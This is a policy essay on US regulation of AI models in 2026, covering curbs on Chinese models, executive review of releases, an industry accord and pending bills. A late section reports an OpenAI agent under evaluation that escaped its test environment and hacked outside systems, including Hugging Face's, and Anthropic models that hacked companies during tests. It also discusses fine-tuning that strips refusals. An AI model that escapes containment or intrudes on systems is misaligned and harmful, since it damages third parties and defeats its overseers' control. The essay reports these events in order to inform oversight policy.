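The committees' 12 recommendations stop well short of a general ban. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the federal government would keep Chinese-developed models out of its own systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop recipients of cybersecurity grants from buying them. This would extend an existing order that bars DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. Contractors could apply for a narrow waiver. The proposed ban would therefore exclude models based on their country of origin, but only in settings chosen according to risk.

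That combination is defensible for the control room of a power station. If tests can't rule out hidden behaviour, the developer's identity is one of the few pieces of evidence available, and the operator gives up little by choosing another model. The case for the ban weakens as it extends to ordinary work. Suppose company A is Chinese and hospital C belongs to the federal health service for veterans. C would have to drop company B's triage software even if it had passed every test. B could then rebuild the software on an American model, lose that model's refusals in fine-tuning without ever checking, and sell it to C again.

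A ban also needs a rule for modified models. Composer 2.5 started from a model developed in Beijing, but an American company did most of the training. A ban on every model with a Chinese ancestor would cover products that are mostly American, while a day of fine-tuning would get around a ban on only unmodified models. Regulators would have to set a threshold, such as a share of compute, much as the Commission did with its one third. The threshold would be harder to justify here, since nobody knows how much retraining removes a hidden behaviour. Distillation also makes a model's nationality harder to define. US agencies assess that six leading Chinese developers ran industrial-scale campaigns to copy abilities from American models, so some of a Chinese model's abilities may come from American ones.

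Restrictions on Chinese models would also hinder researchers. Much of the evidence about modified models comes from people who could download the weights, and several of the studies used Chinese models or compared others with them. Cursor also used a small Qwen model to study how its extra training affected later results. A ban on contract work would not affect most private research, but a university laboratory under a federal contract would need a waiver even to study a Chinese model's flaws. The committees also want the government to evaluate these models systematically, so the waiver would have to be easy to get for that purpose. A general ban would harm research far more, because American researchers would lose access to the strongest open models while attackers could still use them.

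Two of the other recommendations, a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, would help whatever the supplier's country. With such a list, Cursor's customers would have known about Kimi on the first day, and if researchers later found a flaw in Kimi K2.5, every company using it could have checked whether it was affected. The Trump administration is considering a narrower "name and shame" plan, described in Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models*, under which American companies would have to disclose their use of Chinese models. The plan would not require disclosure from a company selling a product built on an American open model, even if the model's refusals had been trained away.

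## Federal approval of models and the bills before Congress, 2026

While House committees investigated Chinese models, the Trump administration had begun to decide when American companies could release their own, without any statute on AI. By early December 2026, members of Congress had introduced several bills that would openly give the government such powers, but none had become law.

### Two models suspended and a third held back

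In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the White House changed its approach to AI. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order also told security agencies to design classified tests for deciding which models the review should cover. Participation was voluntary, and the order stated that it did not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

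Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived on a Friday evening and gave no specific details of the security concern. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which were foreign. The department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

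If hospital C had built its triage software on Fable 5, it would have lost the software overnight through no fault of its own. The order worked so quickly because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers. A similar order against company A could have stopped A's own service, but company B would still have had its downloaded copy.

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The 12-day wait was shorter than the two months a filing takes on average in Beijing, or the 90 days the 2024 American bill allowed for a review.

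The administration reportedly finished its framework for voluntary reviews in early August and kept it secret. Several senators asked for an explanation. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office asks which laws the administration plans to rely on, which officials decide, and whether export controls can lawfully restrict foreign nationals who are already in the country.

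### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short agreement on frontier models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor who also checks them, and a board committee that oversees all this. The accord isn't legally binding, as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge and doesn't specify what an auditor must test.

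The signatories met officials again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by then.

The accord commits only the companies that signed it. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. Modifiers and deployers have no role in it.

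### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration in effect licenses the most advanced models, because it sets their standards, decides who gets them early and approves the date of public release. A company that has watched the government switch off a competitor's product will treat a request as an order. The article accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same, but objects that one president holds this power in near secrecy. No published rule would stop officials from giving one political party early access to a new model, or from favouring a company in which the president's family had invested.

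The administration says it has created no licence, and the June order supports this on paper. Trump prefers companies to police themselves and sees regulation as a threat to American competitiveness. His adviser David Sacks argues that existing security laws would punish a company that neglected security problems (The News, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*). Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, adds that a company that slows down for safety loses ground to rivals that don't, which he calls "a collective action problem" (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*).

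The think tank's case rests on two episodes, and in both the government soon allowed the models to be released. But a company in OpenAI's position did have to wait for permission, which is the central feature of a licence. The arrangement lacks protections for applicants, such as published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The secret framework reportedly covers models based on capability, applying to those that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. In practice, though, the government can hold back only a company that it deals with directly and that still controls its model's weights, which creates an unusual exemption for everyone else. B meets neither condition, so it is outside the system.

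### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July. The bill would put federal oversight into law. It starts from the same threshold as the state laws, 10^26 FLOP, and then adds duties based on total revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates.

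| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety plan that meets federal minimums; hire an outside auditor every year; register |
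| Very large | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Have a licensed verifier judge whether its precautions are adequate, at least every six months |

Under this bill, verifiers would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce, but models would not need approval before release. The Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had passed turned out to be inadequately protected. In return, verifiers would get their own exemption from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few firms might accept the work without this exemption, because one failure could bankrupt them, but it also means that a careless verifier risks little beyond its licence.

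Representative Obernolte's office published a statement defending the spending tiers as a way to let smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. Spending is a better test than California's revenue threshold, which might catch a bank that had only fine-tuned a model and had spent far less than $1 billion on AI. But a company must pass both a spending test and a revenue test to count as large. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on models and sold almost nothing would need neither a safety plan nor an audit, unless its affiliates had revenue. The Under Secretary could raise all the thresholds but not lower them, so models that reach dangerous abilities with less compute would remain below them.

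Company A would probably be in the lowest tier because its training run cost far less than $1 billion and it gives its model away. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for every frontier developer, whereas California can fine only large developers.

As under the state laws, B would probably not be a frontier developer, because its own training was far below the threshold. But the bill, like Illinois's act, omits California's words about what the developer itself has used, so the same small doubt remains, and the possible fine is larger.

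### Releasing weights and opening fine-tuning

In the EU and Colorado, "substantial modification" means a change to an AI system that may transfer responsibility to whoever makes the change. In the FRONTIER Act, it means a significant change by the original developer in how a model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples are adding a feature, enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights.

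Suppose A first offers its model only through its own servers, then publishes the weights six months later. Under the July text, A would have to publish a new report before or at release. The same would apply if A opened a fine-tuning service. This is the right time to require an assessment, because A can still decide against publishing. The state laws in force or signed also require reports on substantially modified models, but they don't specify that releasing weights can count as a substantial modification.

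The duty is weak for a company of A's size. The report must list the risk assessments the developer carried out under its safety plan, but only large developers need a plan. A could therefore announce the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses, and have no assessment to report. A large developer would have to assess the release, but it would decide whether a change is substantial using the method in its own safety plan. Federal criteria, due within 180 days of enactment, would limit that discretion.

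The July text also does not require an assessment to consider what others might do with the weights. A developer could test its model as released, find that it refuses dangerous requests, and publish that result. The fine-tuning experiments showed that such a result is little evidence of how the model will behave once others have fine-tuned it. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for safety plans and could require a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

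B's own fine-tuning doesn't trigger any of this. The model's frontier developer must make the report, and the bill defines "substantial modification" by how a model is deployed, not by whether someone has retrained it. That definition fits awkwardly with the bill's compute count, which includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification", because opening a service or publishing a file uses no training compute.

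### Emergency orders and modified copies

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with new findings. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and wilful violations could lead to ten years in prison.

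An order would normally extend to any model made by changing the original's weights, by fine-tuning, merging or other means. It would also cover models later trained "in substantial part" on the original's outputs, including distilled models. The state frontier laws have no similar provision.

But an order can cover a model without binding the company that runs it. It binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. If B fine-tuned its model on A's servers, A would have to switch it off. If B downloaded the weights from a public site and has never dealt with A, the order would apply to B's model but probably not to B, so B could go on selling to hospital C. Congress could close this gap by binding anyone who distributes a modified copy after receiving notice, but an order still couldn't reach copies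 abroad or copies held anonymously.

The section would also limit the president, because it would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been in force in June, Anthropic would have received a description of the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and a chance of a hearing within weeks. It couldn't have challenged a provisional order in court except on constitutional grounds, and the June suspension lasted less than 45 days. An administration that cited a lesser security concern might still be able to use export controls.

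### State laws and the gap around company B

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the same two sponsors released in June. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the override would have covered even a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI, Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but judged that the override made it do more harm than good.

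The July bill narrowed the override to three subjects related to catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, who audits them and which incidents they report. It also dropped the three-year limit. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, defended the bill as an alternative to a patchwork of fifty state rules.

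States could still regulate how deployers and users use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws such as those on negligence. A state could require C to have a nurse check every ranking. It could probably also require B to test how accurately its software recognises sepsis, since a triage error isn't a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. Colorado's new law on automated decisions would survive for the same reason. The federal bill requires nothing of a company that only uses someone else's model.

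The bill's federal duties apply to frontier developers, which it defines by compute, and B probably isn't one. The override would still cover B, which trains a model, because the bill defines an "artificial intelligence developer" as anyone who trains or owns a model and isn't solely a deployer. A state therefore couldn't require B to publish whether its model still refuses requests for help with weapons, and no federal rule would require it either. State laws already have this gap, and the July text would have stopped states from filling it.

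Trahan's revision removes most of that problem. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. A state could then put a testing duty on fine-tuners. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. The bill may lose its Republican co-author, Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes by early December.

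### Approval before release, and liability

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stricter state laws in place. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards.

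Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, is the only one of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime. Independent verification organisations would check an advanced model, and the developer would need approval before releasing it. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. The bill would answer part of the think tank's complaint, because Congress would have granted the power to approve models and could limit it.

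Whether B needs its own approval under such a scheme depends on what counts as a new model. If every fine-tuned copy of a licensed model needed separate approval, as every fine-tuned copy needed its own evaluation under the 2024 Senate bill, thousands of small companies would have to apply. If approval of A's model covered every later version, the regulator would be approving changes it had never seen. A licence could instead cover modified versions that pass a standard set of safety questions, and require a new application only if a version fails or the modifier used a large amount of compute to train it.

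The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Regulators could also limit how quickly a company's capabilities grow. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Jacobs's office, Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah's own safeguards.

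The draft also holds developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer while doing an innocent task, but not the malware case, in which a criminal uses B's version and the model does what the criminal intended. A wrong triage ranking would also be hard to fit under the provision, since a bad recommendation is not obviously an action against the patient. If B built an agent on A's weights and the agent broke into a supplier's system, a court would need to decide whose model had acted. Congress could settle that question by assigning liability for modified models in the text.

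Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further than the executive order by proposing mandatory third-party testing. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting the power used to shut down its two models, but that doesn't settle whether its draft is wrong, since the FRONTIER Act would also confine emergency powers to one procedure.

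### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In July an OpenAI agent under evaluation escaped from its isolated test environment and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face's. The agent used two OpenAI models, one an advanced internal prototype. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI took responsibility five days later and said it had deliberately left safeguards off during the evaluation. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

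Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. A supporter quoted on Lieu's official website compares this to brakes, which allow a car to go fast. Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has also said he supports a kill switch.

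The bill covers only systems offered to third parties, so it would not have covered the prototype. The exemption is understandable, but the breach showed that a model that can act on the internet can be a threat even when no customer can use it. Even a wider bill would have had a limited effect, because a switch helps only when someone knows when to use it. Hugging Face saw the attack but had no switch and didn't know whom to call. A switch would also do nothing about B's downloaded copy.

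The July FRONTIER Act covers this case better. It requires developers to report loss of control of a frontier model even if nobody is hurt, which California's law does not. If the prototype was above 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI would have had to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control. The bill's emergency orders and its checks on very large developers also apply to internal use. The MONITOR Act's main requirement, approval before release, would have come too late because the agent escaped before any release.

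The SAFE AI draft would require testing before a company uses a model internally, which addresses the problem more directly. But both companies' accidents happened during tests. A law that requires more testing of dangerous abilities should also specify how testers must isolate the model and who is responsible if an outside tester fails to do so.

### Which bills would reach company B

| Proposal | What triggers coverage | What needs approval | Would it reach B? |
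|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Training above 10^26 FLOP; more duties with revenue and spending | Nothing in advance; emergency orders can stop a model | Probably not, and it would bar states from filling the gap |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced models | Nothing in advance, but the government can block a model | Not obviously, though a stricter state law could |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Release | Only if a fine-tuned copy counts as a new model |
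| SAFE AI draft | Frontier models | Models must meet federal standards, and the government can block them | Only if a fine-tuned copy counts as a new model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The most powerful systems offered to third parties | Nothing; the developer must be able to shut the system down | Unlikely |

None of these proposals is aimed at deployers, so hospital C's duties would continue to come from state law, medical regulators and the courts.

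### Prospects in December 2026

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly negotiating another bill, but in October *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described the talks as a long way from a deal.

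The FRONTIER Act has made the most formal progress, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as still pending in committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. These majorities will let them choose which bills get a hearing, but most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) expects Democrats to get some help from sceptical Republicans but still have difficulty passing legislation, because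 Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. The SAFE AI draft has one Republican backer so far. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would not begin until September 2028.
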